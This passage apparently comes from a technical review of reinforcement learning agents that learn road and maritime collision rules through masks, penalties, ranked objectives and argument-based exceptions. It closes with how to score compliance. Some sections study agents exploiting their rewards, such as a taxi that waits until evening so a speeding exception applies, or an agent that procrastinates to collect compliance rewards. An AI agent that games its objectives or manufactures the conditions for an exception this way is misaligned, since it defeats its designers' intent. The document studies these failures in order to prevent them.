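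This last manoeuvre may conflict with Rule 17. Steering behind a ship that is crossing from the left would normally mean turning to port, which the rule discourages, because the ship's stern is on the left. If the emergency rule takes effect while action is still optional, the controller could make this turn. The violation count would not include the turn, because the count covers only the ordinary encounter rules.

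When the agent's vessel has to give way, the software searches for lawful manoeuvres. It starts with turns of at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, then extends each one in 40-second segments. In each segment, the vessel either keeps turning or straightens out at the same speed or faster. A manoeuvre passes if the ships stay apart throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end. The agent chooses among the manoeuvres that pass.

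The agent therefore decides how to travel towards its goal and which lawful turn to make, but never whether to stand on or give way.

### Results

The table shows the average results. The researchers also switched on the mask for the baseline and rule-reward agents after training, without training them further.

| Agent | Mask during test | Goal reached, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Violations per episode, constructed | Goal reached, recorded | Collisions, recorded | Violations per episode, recorded |
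|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | Off | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline | On | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | On | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Masked | On | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

On the constructed encounters, the rule-reward agents had 15% fewer violations than the baseline agents. They also collided slightly less often, about 17 times in 600 encounters compared with 19. On recorded traffic, each type of agent collided in 0.41% of episodes, or two out of 490.

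The rule-reward agents broke slightly more rules than the baseline agents on recorded traffic, 0.82 per episode against 0.75. That is three or four extra violations per agent over 49 encounters. The difference is too small to show that the extra penalty did harm, but there is no sign that the improvement on constructed encounters carried over.

The violation count is also hard to interpret because it counts some violations per time step and others per encounter. A stand-on vessel gets one violation for every ten-second step in which it breaks its duty, while a vessel that completely fails to give way gets one for the whole encounter. An agent that turned away for five minutes when it should have stood on would therefore have 30 violations, three times as many as an agent that failed to give way in ten separate encounters.

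Each episode has only one other ship, so the agent will seldom have to give way more than once or twice. An average of 2.65 must therefore consist largely of stand-on violations. The fall to 2.24 could mean that the rule-reward agents broke the stand-on rule less often, or just as often but for a shorter time. They might even have given way less reliably, with shorter stand-on violations offsetting the extra failures to give way. Separate percentages for each duty would show which of these happened.

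### Why the extra penalty taught so little

The rule-reward agent's extra penalty comes from *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It does not depend on whether the agent has broken a formal rule. Its size is:

α / (1 + exp(γ|φ|)) × exp((ζᵥv − ζ_d)d)

*d* is the distance to the other ship, *v* is that ship's speed along the line between the two, and φ is the angle between the agent's heading and the direction of the other ship. The remaining symbols are constants. The agent generally receives a larger penalty for a nearby ship straight ahead than for a distant one off to the side.

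This penalty is reasonable for discouraging close encounters, but it does a poor job of teaching the agent which ship should give way. The formula uses the size of the angle but not its sign, so unless the constants differ between the two sides, the agent receives the same penalty for a ship 40 degrees to port as for one 40 degrees to starboard. In a crossing, however, the agent has to stand on for a ship to port and give way to one to starboard. A stand-on vessel may even reduce its penalty by breaking the rule and turning away early.

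The constructed encounters probably made this worse. The other ship holds its course even when it has a duty to give way, so an agent without a mask or an emergency controller would often collide if it held its own course to the end. It therefore makes sense for the agent to learn to give way to every ship, preferably early, which avoids collisions but breaks the stand-on rule.

The agents may also have lacked information. Each observation consists of 27 numbers, which include the other ship's distance, its angle from the agent's vessel and how fast the distance is changing, sorted into four sectors around the vessel. They don't include the other ship's heading or how fast its bearing is changing. Two ships at the same angle and distance, closing at the same rate, can therefore look identical to the agent even if one is on a collision course and the other will pass well clear. The formal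 rules impose a duty only in the first case.

The networks have no memory of earlier observations that might distinguish the two. The mask uses the other ship's exact position, heading and speed. It also keeps the agent under the same give-way rule until the collision course ends, which provides some of the memory needed to apply the overtaking rule.

Better information can greatly improve collision avoidance. In *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023) trained agents to steer among several moving obstacles in a simulator that represented no particular kind of traffic. Giving the agents estimates of how close each obstacle would come, and when, doubled their performance, measured by reward. In their simulator, this was equivalent to halving the number of collisions. The main experiment had no right-of-way rules, so it does not show whether the same information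 would improve compliance with them.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) later corrected several of these weaknesses in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. They gave their agents the other ship's speed and relative heading, a network with memory, and a penalty for each breach of the formal give-way rules. The other ship also followed the rules, for example by turning right in a head-on encounter. Agents with ordinary training complied in about 78% of the encounters where a give-way rule applied, and agents that also trained on encounters designed to make them fail did better.

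This is much stronger evidence that rewards can teach ship agents to give way. The result cannot be compared directly with a count of 2.24 violations per episode, and so many features of the experiment changed that it cannot be attributed to any one of them. Müller and colleagues tested only the three give-way rules, so an agent that always turned away from other ships could do well without learning when to stand on.

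### Enforcement and learning

The masked agents' perfect record is weak evidence of learning because the mask enforces the same formal rules that the test uses to count violations. The baseline agents averaged 2.65 violations per episode on the constructed encounters, but none when the researchers switched on the mask without changing the agents' policies.

The evidence shows that the enforcement works. Krasowski and Althoff prove that their software keeps the agent within the formal encounter rules, and the test found no violations. The proof does not guarantee that the agent avoids collisions, but none of the ten masked agents collided in any of the 600 constructed test encounters. In these simulations, the software always had the other ship's exact position.

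The published results do not include a test of the masked agents with the mask switched off, which would show how much they had learned about the rules. There is reason to expect the agents to do badly in such a test, because under the mask they never take a forbidden action and so never learn from the consequences. When an agent has to stand on, the mask leaves it only one action. Its policy could prefer a sharp turn to port in that situation throughout training, and this would not show in its behaviour or rewards.

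#### Switching on the mask after training

Agents that had trained without the mask reached their goal less often when it was applied. On the constructed encounters, the share of episodes in which they reached it fell from 86.8% to 44.0% for the baseline agents and from 90.7% to 47.6% for the rule-reward agents. Agents that had trained under the mask reached their goal in 86.3% of episodes, so the rules themselves cannot explain such a large drop.

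Krasowski and Althoff attribute the drop to distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in use. The mask forces the vessel into turns its own policy would not have made. These turns may take the vessel well away from its usual path, to positions from which the agent has little experience of steering back to the goal.

The agents may also have relied on forbidden manoeuvres. An agent might have learned to reach its goal by turning left in front of a ship that it should have avoided by turning right. Without that left turn, it would fail to get past the other ship even in familiar positions. Both explanations could be true, because losing a manoeuvre it relied on can also lead an agent into unfamiliar positions.

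The two explanations can be tested in different ways. If unfamiliar positions are the problem, the agents should do almost as badly without the mask when they start from those positions. If the agents depended on forbidden manoeuvres, failures should be concentrated in episodes where the mask blocked the action the agent would have chosen. A record of how the failed episodes ended would also help, because an agent can fail by stopping, leaving the area or running out of time.

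On recorded traffic, switching on the mask after training reduced the goal-reaching rate by only about two to five percentage points. These encounters were easier than the constructed ones, and the emergency controller acted in about 2% of time steps rather than 10%. Under both explanations, the drop should be smaller when the mask intervenes less.

On recorded traffic, the late-masked agents reached the goal slightly more often than agents trained under the mask, but the differences were not statistically significant. Training under the mask therefore showed an advantage only in the constructed encounters, which were more dangerous.

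### Encounters with three or more vessels

All these experiments involve only two ships, so they do not test the conflicts between duties that a third can create. Lercher and colleagues give the example of a vessel that one ship is overtaking while another approaches from its right on a crossing course. Under Krasowski and Althoff's formal rules, the vessel would have to turn by less than 10 degrees for the overtaking ship and by at least 20 degrees for the crossing one, which is impossible if both encounters last long enough. A mask that enforced each rule separately would then leave the agent with no permitted action.

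Müller and colleagues, who also consider only two ships, call for formal rules that ships can always satisfy. Otherwise, it is easy to construct encounters in which even a perfect agent must break a rule.

Some reinforcement-learning studies train several ships together. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, covers head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, as well as the stand-on vessel's right to act when a collision threatens. Lercher and colleagues object that existing multi-ship methods commonly add all objectives into one score. When duties conflict, the weights determine which one the agent breaks, and the total score does not show which it was.

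Their own method is a planner that does not learn. It ranks avoiding collisions above the other duties but does not rank giving way against standing on, because the COLREGs do not. Krasowski and Althoff's system ranks giving way above standing on, as do many others. This difference hardly matters when there are only two ships.

The planner gives each vessel a limited set of possible paths and looks for combinations in which no vessel could do better, by its own priorities, by changing its path alone. From these, it selects the combination with the least serious collisions and then the best overall compliance with the encounter rules. Lercher and colleagues tried it on seven encounters:

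| Encounter | Vessels | Duties broken |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | None |
| Crossing, one vessel fishing | 2 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 stand-on |
| Triangle, one vessel fishing | 3 | 1 stand-on |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 stand-on |
| Mixed group, one vessel fishing and one sailing | 4 | 3 stand-on, 2 give-way |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 stand-on, 1 give-way |

No vessels collided. In the triangle of power-driven vessels, each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned right, so each gave way correctly but broke its stand-on duty. A test that counted violations without allowing for the conflict between these duties would record three failures, even though this may have been the best available outcome.

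Lercher and colleagues checked every violation and found that all of them were forced, by which they mean the vessel could not have obeyed the rule without doing worse on another rule that was not of lower priority. The check changes one vessel's path at a time and considers only the planner's candidate paths, so a violation can count as forced even if all the vessels could have complied by changing their paths together.

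They also made one vessel ignore the rules and head straight for its goal at full speed. Their test identified the rule-breaker in three of four trials. In the fourth, the vessel had to stand on for both of the others, so holding its course was lawful. Even an agent that had learned nothing about other ships would break no rules in that position.

The results are a useful guide to what a learning agent should do in such encounters, but they do not show that an agent could learn to do it. Each vessel chooses its whole path before the encounter begins, whereas a learning agent has to respond as the situation develops.

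### The order among types of vessel

Few published tests seem to cover Rule 18, which requires power-driven vessels to keep clear of sailing and fishing vessels, among others. Krasowski and Althoff simulate only power-driven vessels, as do Müller and colleagues, so the rule never applies. Planning methods that do not learn often have the same limit. *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) considers only Rules 13 to 17 for power-driven vessels, and *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) adds only Rule 8.

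Lercher and colleagues are an exception because they devised encounters with fishing and sailing vessels, though they tested a planner. When a power-driven vessel and a fishing vessel met on crossing courses, both complied fully. Rule 18 determines who gives way within each pair of vessels, but not which pair takes precedence when duties conflict. For encounters between three vessels, the researchers therefore added a hypothetical requirement that a vessel should first meet its duties towards the vessel with the highest priority.

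In the triangle with a fishing vessel, the planner found 92 stable combinations of paths that were consistent with the law. The added requirement reduced these to 50. In all 42 that it ruled out, a power-driven vessel had failed to give way to the fishing vessel. Writing Rule 18 into the pairwise duties was therefore not enough to protect the fishing vessel once a third ship was present.

Even with the added requirement, one vessel in the four-vessel encounter failed to give way to the fishing vessel, because every path that gave way did worse on another duty that the ranking did not place below giving way.

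A learning agent would also need to know what kind of vessel it had met. The observations that Krasowski and Althoff provide do not include this, so their agents could not learn Rule 18 even if other types of vessel were added to the simulator. For example, when a vessel approaches from the left on a crossing course, the agent's vessel should stand on if the other is power-driven but give way if it is a yacht under sail. An agent that could not tell them apart would have to treat both the same way, and would be wrong about one of them.

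## What can penalties teach, and where do they fail?

Most of the road and ship agents described so far learned from penalties. What an agent learns from a penalty depends on how the penalty compares with everything else the agent can gain or lose. Two invented examples show how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a penalty that looks reasonable.

### Penalties that end the episode

Suppose a vehicle earns 0.5 for driving slowly or 1 for driving fast, and the rest of the episode is worth a further V. If it drives fast without an exemption, it instead gets −1 and the episode ends, as in GridDrive.

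The agent is unsure whether it is exempt. Perhaps it cannot observe whether its ambulance is on a call, or perhaps it has not yet learned that this matters. If p is the probability that it is exempt and later rewards count in full, the expected returns are:

- Slow: 0.5 + V
- Fast: p(1 + V) − (1 − p)

Driving fast is therefore better only if p > (1.5 + V) / (2 + V). The agent has to be more than 75% sure of its exemption when V is 0, and about 96% sure when V is 10. The same nominal penalty discourages legitimate exceptions more when the agent has more to lose. V tends to rise during training, so an agent may become more reluctant to try an exemption as its driving improves.

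Most of this effect comes from ending the episode. With V at 10, removing the −1 would lower the threshold only to about 95%. If the episode continued after the −1, the threshold would be 75% whatever V was. A high threshold may be right outside a school, where wrongly applying an exception could kill a child, but this scheme sets the threshold by how much reward lies ahead, regardless of who might get hurt.

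An agent that knows it is exempt does not have this problem, because p is then 1 and driving fast always earns more reward. Giving the agent clearer information about the vehicle's status may therefore help as much as changing the penalty.

### When small penalties outweigh a large one

Now suppose a designer wants avoiding collisions to have priority over staying in the correct lane. A collision costs 1 and each step in the wrong lane costs 0.1. A line of parked trucks blocks the lane, and the agent can either drive round it or hit it. If driving round takes ten steps, the two choices cost the same. If it takes eleven, the detour costs 1.1 and the agent does better by hitting a truck. (This ignores discounting and assumes that the episode continues after the collision.)

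A weighted sum preserves a strict priority only if the smallest possible improvement on the higher rule outweighs the largest possible loss on everything below it. If an agent can lose up to 20 points for being in the wrong lane during a 200-step episode, the collision penalty must exceed 20, and it must be larger still if the agent also earns rewards for progress. Chang and colleagues give ranked rules weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which meet this condition because each rule counts only once, however long the car violates it. The same weights would not meet it if they applied at every step.

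Uncertainty makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose one step in the wrong lane reduces the chance of a collision by one in a thousand. With a collision penalty of 1, that step lowers the expected collision penalty by 0.001 but adds a lane penalty of 0.1, so the agent stays in its lane. If avoiding collisions has strict priority over keeping to the lane, the agent should move over, but it will do so only if the collision penalty is above 100. In a simulator with a finite number of states and actions, some penalty is large enough for every case. On a continuous road, the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no such penalty.

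### Optimising the higher objective first

Lexicographic learning keeps the objectives separate, so it doesn't need the weights. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) describes an agent that learns two values for each action, one for future violations and one for future reward. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In the truck example, an agent that put avoiding collisions first would drive round the trucks however long they were.

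If all violations carry the same penalty, its size does not matter. Emery Neufeld, whose method Schiehl builds on, proved this for any fixed penalty. It holds because multiplying every violation value by ten does not change which action has the best value. If different rules carry different penalties within the same objective, their relative sizes still matter.

Strict priority can also fail, because it keeps only the actions with the best violation value, and learned values are never exact. When Neufeld used an approximate value function in Pac-Man, the agent stayed where it was because every other action seemed to risk a violation. Schiehl therefore used a method that also keeps actions whose violation values are within a tolerance of the best.

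Schiehl's agents had to win at Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating one earns 200 points. He trained agents that stored a separate value for every situation in a table, and others that estimated values with a neural network. For comparison, he trained similar agents without the rule:

| Maze | Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Table, no rule | 81.8% | 586 |
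| Small | Network, no rule | 94.5% | 993 |
| Small | Table, rule first | 95.5% | 37 |
| Small | Network, rule first | 95.0% | 1 |
| Large | Network, no rule | 17.1% | 1,080 |
| Large | Network, rule first | 3.0% | 1,188 |

On average across five agents in the small maze, giving the rule priority almost eliminated violations without reducing the number of wins. In the large maze, the agent with the rule ate more ghosts than the one without it.

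This failure may have little to do with the ranking. Both agents in the large maze trained for only 9,000 games, and when Schiehl trained a network without the rule for 54,000, it won 68% of its games. He also lacked the computing power to try many other network designs. But the result shows that putting a rule first in the algorithm does not ensure that the agent obeys it, because the agent relies on its own estimates of violations, which can be wrong.

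The good result in the small maze is not clear evidence for strict priority either. The network's tolerance for violations rose to 1 by the end of training, which equals the penalty for eating a ghost. If applied literally, this tolerance would often let the agent consider an action that led to one extra violation.

### Tracking violations with restraining bolts

Many rules concern a sequence of events, so the software has to keep track of past events to assign penalties. A restraining bolt does this with temporal logic. The original version gives the agent extra reward for satisfying formulas that describe the desired behaviour. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) introduced normative restraining bolts, which instead use formulas that describe violations and penalise the agent when one becomes true.

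Software converts each formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine that changes state as events occur. The agent gets the penalty when the monitor reaches a state that represents a violation. For example, a monitor for the Massachusetts red-light rule could enter a "must stop" state when an exempt ambulance arrives at the light. It would return to its normal state if the ambulance stopped, and register a violation if the ambulance crossed before stopping.

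The agent observes the monitor's state along with its surroundings, so it has the memory it needs to predict the penalty. At sea, a monitor could record that an encounter began with one vessel overtaking another.

The monitor resets after a violation. Otherwise, a formula such as "the agent eventually crosses on red" would stay true for the rest of the episode, and the agent would have no reason to avoid crossing on red again.

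Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Their agent trained for 5,000 episodes in each case.

One test of an exception banned the merchant from cutting wood unless it had none. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but gained 100 if it was carrying none, which cancelled the penalty. It cut wood exactly once. Similarly, an ambulance could get −1 for crossing on red and +1 for doing so while exempt.

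The condition for the +1 has to include every condition for the −1. If a designer wrote only "exempt and crossing", the ambulance would also earn a point for crossing on green and might learn to drive back and forth over the line.

The merchant had a strong incentive to use its exception because each piece of wood earned 50 points when collected and another 100 at the market. It could also observe whether it was carrying wood. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could learn an exception that was profitable and easy to recognise. An ambulance that saves only a few seconds at a red light has a much weaker incentive to use its exception.

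In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50 points. It chose a shorter route with fewer resources. A penalty on the current state alone could not express this deadline, because the violation depends on where the merchant has been since leaving home.

### Duties that arise after a violation

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only to someone who has already broken another rule. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers' article about their own work, gives a driving example. A driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

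An agent cannot learn such a duty if its episode ends at the first violation, because it gets no practice in situations where it has already done something wrong. In GridDrive, for example, the episode ends when a vehicle speeds, so the vehicle cannot learn to slow down again. Ending the episode may still be a strong deterrent.

A separate penalty for each duty solves this. In the merchant's world, bandits attack anyone who enters a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering and a further 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then went around a second one, although the route through it had more resources. Without the monitor's reset, it would have entered the second area too.

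When breaking a rule creates a new duty, obeying that duty should not cancel the original violation. A driver who hits a parked car has to stop and leave contact details, but doing so does not make the collision lawful. If an agent were penalized only for hitting a car and then driving off, it could hit any number of cars without penalty if it stopped each time.

Schiehl tested this distinction in a tiny Pac-Man maze with a ghost on each side. The agent should not eat either ghost, but if it ate one, it should choose the orange one. When the agent could stay still, it did so in every test and lost the game without eating a ghost. When it had to move east or west, it always went east and ate the orange ghost.

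This is the right behaviour, but the orange ghost was always on the east side. The agent may have learned a preference between ghosts or merely that going east brought a smaller penalty. Swapping the ghosts' positions in a test would show which it had learned.

### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Neufeld and colleagues switched from rewards to penalties because rewards can make an agent waste time. For example, a car on an empty road satisfies the rule "if pedestrians are at a crossing, stop" because the "if" part is false. An agent rewarded at every step for satisfying the rule can therefore collect more of these rewards by delaying its arrival.

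They worked through an example in which a merchant gets r points for every step at which it does not break the ban on cutting wood. It starts in a dangerous area and can follow one of three plans:

- Obey the ban, collect some ore and take it to the market.
- Collect both ore and wood and take them to the market.
- Stay in the dangerous area for 15 steps, until the bandits have done the maximum damage and the episode ends with a penalty of 50.

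Cutting wood earns 50 points at once and another 100 at the market six steps later, but it forfeits r for one step. The lawful plan is better only if r is more than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is about 103.1 when γ = 0.9.

However, the merchant collects r for only ten steps if it goes to the market, and for 15 if it stays in the dangerous area. Going to the market is better only if r is less than about 60.0. Since r can't be both above 103.1 and below 60.0, the merchant either ignores the ban or never gets to the market.

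The researchers conclude that in some scenarios an agent will ignore a norm or procrastinate whatever rewards the designer chooses. This result applies to rewards for compliance, not to penalties. If the merchant instead lost points only when it cut wood, staying in the dangerous area would earn nothing, and any penalty above 103.1 would make the lawful plan the best of the three.

The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the same formulas show that the lawful plan is best for any r between about 76 and 123. That range shrinks to about 76 to 80 if the merchant can also wait for a while and then finish the job. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that changing the discount factor might help, but note that the designer may already have tuned it to help the agent learn its main task.

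#### Calculating the penalties

With normative restraining bolts, the designer must still find the right penalties by trial and error. This becomes difficult when rules conflict, for the same reason as in the truck example. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced an ordered version of the bolts that treats each rule as a separate objective.

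The designer ranks the rules, and an algorithm calculates how large each penalty must be. According to the AIhub article, an agent that learns optimal behaviour with these penalties will violate the rules as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked rules. The designer can also switch individual rules on and off without retraining the agent, which the earlier version required after a change.

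In one test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline had priority. It crossed one dangerous area because that was the only way to leave its starting point. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the safe route.

The guarantee applies only if the agent finds the optimal policy. That is realistic in a small grid world, where an agent can try every action in every situation many times. In Schiehl's large maze, the network was far from optimal, even though the maze is much simpler than a road.

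### Exceptions that depend on an argument

Using a penalty also requires deciding whether an exception applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, leaves this decision to software models of interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police. His system, π-NoCCHIO, uses the same kind of abstract argumentation as the cultures of Raymond and colleagues, but the arguments are about a rule instead of a right of way.

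Suppose a taxi stops on the road to pick up a passenger:

1. The rule against stopping on the road applies.
2. The taxi company's model argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the rule.
3. The police model replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the taxi company's argument.

The rule therefore applies again, and the agent gets a violation signal of −1. Without the parking space, the exception would still apply and the signal would be 0. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can settle the dispute.

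The agent learns violations and rewards separately and prioritizes avoiding violations, much like Schiehl's agents. After training, it no longer needs the arguments. A company could therefore remove them from the vehicle to keep its reasons private, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators.

Alcaraz tested the system with a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi earned points for taking a passenger to a building and lost points for the time it took. The rules prohibited speeding, stopping on the road and driving on the pavement, but allowed the taxi to speed in the evening with a passenger aboard. Each agent trained for two million steps.

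In the basic version, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking the rules. It lost the other two points by taking an unnecessary step back before picking up its passenger. The taxi's exemption from the ban on stopping began with its working day, but it could observe the time only roughly, so it could not detect exactly when the exemption started.

In another version, the taxi lost no points for time until the passenger was aboard. It reached the maximum of 140.5 points, again without a violation, but did so by waiting to collect the passenger until evening, when it could legally drive fast.

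Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent had learned to create the conditions under which the exception applies. An ambulance crew could do something similar by delaying a routine transfer until it became an emergency. A larger penalty or a stricter priority would not help, because the taxi broke no rule. The designer would have to change the rule, penalize the agent for making the passenger wait, or detect the avoidance, for which Alcaraz proposes several methods.

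He also tested a tolerance on a map where a small piece of pavement offered a shortcut. The strict taxi stayed on the road, while one with a tolerance of 1 cut across the pavement and earned more. The tolerance applies to each decision separately, not to the whole journey, so on a map with ten such shortcuts the taxi might take all of them.

Alcaraz wrote the rules and exceptions for this test by hand. Both taxis used his system, so the experiments do not show whether arguments and separate objectives work better than an ordinary penalty with the same exceptions.

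### Penalties or hard constraints?

Because penalties are hard to set, a designer might instead remove forbidden actions, as Krasowski and Althoff did with action masking. The main objection is that an agent sometimes has to break a rule, since every action may be forbidden when two duties conflict. An agent that can never break a rule also cannot practise the duties that follow a violation.

A filter that checks only the present step can also cause violations. Alcaraz points out that a lawful action may make a worse violation unavoidable later. For example, a car that keeps to the speed limit while overtaking a truck may still be alongside it when it reaches a no-overtaking sign. An agent that learns the long-term penalties for violations could choose the lesser one and speed briefly to finish overtaking. This objection is weaker against software that checks whole manoeuvres in advance,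 as Krasowski and Althoff's does for the give-way rules.

An agent can learn to break a rule when the reward outweighs the penalty. Alcaraz opposes subtracting penalties from the ordinary reward because, if the reward has no upper limit, the agent may find one large enough to justify any violation. Giving avoidance of violations priority over reward removes that incentive, but the agent still has to learn to predict violations. Masking doesn't require the agent to learn this, and in Krasowski and Althoff's tests it prevented every violation of the encounter rules.

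Designers can use both. Schiehl compares his agents with earlier ones that used a filter in the small Pac-Man maze. This filter allows the actions that break the fewest rules, so it always leaves at least one. All the agents trained for 9,000 games:

| Training | Filter in the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | On | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalties | Off | 82.0% | 142 |
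| Penalties | On | 86.3% | 1 |
| Schiehl's network, rule first | Off | 98.7% | 0 |

The agent trained without the rule did badly once the filter blocked its usual moves, much like the ships masked only after training. The agent trained with penalties did slightly better with the filter than without it, probably because it had already learned to play without eating many ghosts. Schiehl's network did best without a filter, but he still suggests adding one where safety is critical.

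The filter missed one ghost because the agent reached it in the same step as the pellet that makes ghosts edible, and the software that checks for violations did not count this as eating a ghost.

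## How should rule-following be scored?

Schiehl reported games won and ghosts eaten separately. A single total would have hidden that one filtered agent ate no ghosts but lost more than half its games. Scores for rules with exceptions also need to separate two opposite errors, breaking a rule that applies to the agent and following a rule from which it is exempt.

### Missed and false exceptions

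Suppose three ambulance agents each make 1,000 decisions at red lights. In 50 of those decisions the ambulance is exempt and should cross, and in the other 950 it must stop. The last column uses the invented losses from the earlier red-light example, 0.5 for stopping needlessly and 5.5 for crossing unlawfully.

| Agent | Exemptions used | Unlawful crossings | Correct decisions | Missed-exception rate | False-exception rate | Return lost |
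|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 25 |
| Usually right | 45 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 99% | 10% | 0.5% | 30 |
| Crosses too readily | 50 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 95% | 0% | 5.3% | 275 |

The agent that always stops is right 95% of the time overall, but never when it is exempt from stopping. The agent that crosses too readily has the same overall accuracy, although it makes entirely different mistakes. Return gives these two agents different scores, but it ranks the agent that never learned the exception above the one that is usually right.

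Three rates avoid these problems:

- Violations per occasion: the number of times the agent broke a rule, divided by the number of occasions on which the rule bound it.
- Missed-exception rate: the share of exempt occasions on which the agent behaved as if bound, counting only those where it had a reason to use the exemption.
- False-exception rate: the share of bound occasions on which the agent behaved as if exempt.

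For a simple ban such as the red light, the first and third rates are the same. They differ for rules that an agent can break by degrees. Suppose the speed limit is 4 for ordinary traffic and 10 for an ambulance on a call. An ambulance returning to the garage breaks the limit at 5, but it is driving as if it were on a call only at about 10.

The false-exception rate is most useful when measured on cases that resemble the exception. Suppose 20 of the 950 ordinary decisions involve an ambulance returning to the garage, and the second agent makes all five of its unlawful crossings in those 20. Its false-exception rate is 0.5% overall but 25% in the cases that test whether it knows the condition.

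An agent can often miss an exception without breaking a rule. For example, an ambulance crew may lawfully wait at a red light, so counting violations alone will never detect the missed exception. At sea, a missed exception can become a violation if a stand-on vessel holds its course for too long.

Each rule needs its own rates. A speed limit applies at every moment of a drive, while a car may need to make way for an ambulance only once in many hours, so an average over all decisions mostly measures speeding. The rates should also be reported with a measure of task success, because a car that stays parked breaks few rules. Krasowski and Althoff's late-masked ships broke none of the formal encounter rules, but reached their goal in fewer than half of the constructed encounters.

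The CARLA Leaderboard provides part of this breakdown. Its results file lists each infraction by type and location, but the overall summary gives infractions per kilometre, according to CARLA. A car that meets no ambulances in 100 kilometres gets the same rate of zero as one that meets 50 and yields to them all.

### Comparison with a driver that knows the rules

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a fully informed driver could achieve. For example, Sovrano and colleagues' best score on GridDrive's Hard ruleset was 3.14, which would be 90% of the maximum if the maximum were 3.5, but only 17% if it were 18. The simulator already calculates every limit, so a designer could estimate the maximum by writing a program that looks up the limits, plans a route and drives the same maps as the agent.

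Such a reference policy also shows which violations an agent could have avoided. A learning agent that committed three violations in the triangle of power-driven vessels would match Lercher and colleagues' planner, but three violations in a simple crossing would be a bad result.

If the reference policy uses facts that the agent cannot observe, the agent may score worse because it has not learned the rule or because it lacks the information to apply it. A second reference policy, limited to the agent's own observations, would help distinguish these causes. For example, if that policy also failed in the overtaking case at sea, the cause would be the agent's lack of memory rather than poor training.

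A reference score can change how good a result looks, as it does in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in scenes from real drives. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the benchmark's second version, in which a planner called DrivoR scored 54.5 out of 100. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that receives the true positions of other vehicles and a detailed map, scored 56.6, the highest result in March 2026. DrivoR's score therefore looks much better beside this reference than it does alone. PDM-Closed is still an imperfect reference, because it got full marks for progress but only about 30 to 36 on one of the comfort measures, so a better planner could presumably beat it.

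### Graded scores for the collision regulations

At sea, a vessel can turn the right way but too late, or by too little for the other crew to notice. In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers often called their systems compliant without defining the term. They proposed scoring compliance with each of Rules 13 to 17 from 0 to 100%, with scores calculated from the vessels' tracks and based on case law and practice at sea.

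Their software first uses the geometry at the moment of detection to classify the encounter. Each vessel then starts with full marks and loses some for each shortcoming:

| Duty | What lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Give way (Rule 16) | Acting late, changing course or speed too little, passing too close, hindering the stand-on vessel |
| Overtake (Rule 13) | The same, and crossing close ahead of the other vessel |
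| Meet head-on (Rule 14) | Failing to turn to starboard, turning late or too little, not passing port to port |
| Give way when crossing (Rule 15) | The same as for Rule 16, and passing ahead of the other vessel |
| Stand on (Rule 17) | Changing course or speed without good reason, passing too close |

The deductions grow with the size of the fault. A stand-on vessel loses nothing for changing course by up to 2 degrees, then progressively more up to a maximum of 50 points at 30 degrees. A 16-degree turn therefore loses it 25 points, and slowing down by a fifth loses it another 10. A give-way vessel that waits until half the detection distance has gone before acting receives half the maximum deduction for delay.

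In a head-on encounter, one suggested formula for how the vessels pass is:

((sin α − 1) / 2)² × ((sin β − 1) / 2)²

Here α and β are the angles from each vessel's bow to the other vessel when the two are closest, with starboard positive. If both angles are −90 degrees, the vessels pass exactly port to port and the result is 100%. If both are −45 degrees, the result falls to about 53%, which could indicate that one of the vessels turned late. A starboard-to-starboard passing gets zero.

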